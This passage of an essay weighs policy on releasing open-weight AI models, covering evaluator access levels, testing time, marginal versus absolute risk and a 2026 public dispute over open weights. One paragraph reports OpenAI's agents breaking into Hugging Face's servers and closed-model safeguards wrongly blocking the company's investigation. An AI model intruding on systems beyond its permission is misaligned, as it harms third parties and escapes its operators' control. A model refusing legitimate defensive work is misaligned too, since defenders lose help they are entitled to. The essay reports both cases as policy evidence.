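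Publishers worry that evaluators will leak the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum partly because stronger access carries more risk. This worry is weaker for a publisher that plans to post the weights a month later, though a leak would remove its option to cancel the release. Casper and colleagues suggest letting evaluators run any computation on the publisher's servers without letting them copy the weights, or inviting them to work on site.

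*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standard levels that combine access to a model with information about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Substantial | Large gains in capability |
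| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Leaps in capability, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

Charnock and colleagues relate these levels to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it. The uses they suggest for each level depend mostly on how capable the model is, so a publisher could follow their suggestions and still break the matching rule. For example, a minor update to an open model might qualify for AL1, although every recipient could fine-tune it. Charnock and colleagues do note that fine-tuning access is especially valuable for models that users can modify.

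Evaluators also need time. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. A week is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

The UK AI Security Institute considers full-access audits among the most important techniques for managing the risks of open models. It also says that testing a model's worst-case abilities after hostile fine-tuning is a crucial step for such releases.

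### What a release adds to existing dangers

Both OpenAI and Thinking Machines compared their models with others that people could already download. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that studies of open models should estimate marginal risk, which depends on what a release adds to existing tools such as web search and closed models, and on how well existing defences would cope with it. If a criminal can get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model does little to protect the public and deprives honest users of its benefits.

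This approach can let risk build up when many publishers use it in turn. Suppose a model that scores 60 or higher on a biology test would give beginners serious help, and the best open model scores 40. Each publisher is willing to release a model that scores up to 3 points higher than the best one available, because a difference that small is hard to distinguish from noise. After seven releases that each add 3 points, the best open model scores 61, although no publisher found a material increase in risk.

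Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A publisher could set a fixed limit, say a score of 50 on this test, and withhold the weights of any model whose altered version exceeds it, regardless of what others have released. That would protect the public only if other publishers kept to a similar limit. A publisher acting alone may lose customers without preventing any harm.

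### The 2026 dispute over open weights

This disagreement became public in July 2026. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, had come close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration was considering action against open models. Companies replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 70 signed at first, and Willison (2026) counted 235 by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*.

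The signatory companies accept that publishers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Their best argument is that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and practise against realistic attacks. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached without outsiders noticing, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

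An incident that same month supports them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and when the company tried to investigate, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open models instead. Refusals can therefore hurt defenders in an emergency, but the case doesn't show that everyone needs the weights. A closed-model provider could have given Hugging Face's staff a version with fewer restrictions if it had vetted them beforehand.

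Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Anthropic's website that he agreed with much of it and had never advocated a ban. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would be pointless as protection against misuse, because the people who carry out attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

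His main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, using widely available materials. Developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case, and if the model were open, nobody could withdraw it in the meantime. He wants tests for biological, cyber and alignment risks to be mandatory before any sufficiently capable model is released, whether open or closed.

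Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amodei denies that he wants protection from competition. Google and OpenAI also sell access to closed models, but both signed.

They disagree more about how much evidence should be enough to restrict a release than about testing. The signatories support rigorous evaluation but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This rule is workable for a query service, because the provider can respond after the first incident. With an open release, thousands of people may already have copies by the time the first harm is demonstrated. But a publisher that waits for proof of safety could wait forever, leaving defenders without the model.

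Better evidence would help, and it may favour different sides in different fields. In cybersecurity, researchers could record how many of the flaws that an open model finds are fixed before anyone exploits them. If most are, the signatories are probably right about that field. In biology, researchers could compare how far beginners get on harmless laboratory tasks when they use an altered open model, a closed model or only a search engine. A small difference would support the marginal-risk view, and a large one would support Amodei, especially if defences remained slow.

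How long open models take to catch up with closed ones also matters. If an equally capable open model will appear in four months regardless, withholding a model delays access to its capabilities by only four months. That may be enough time to fix a good deal of software, but it is far too short to prepare for a new disease.
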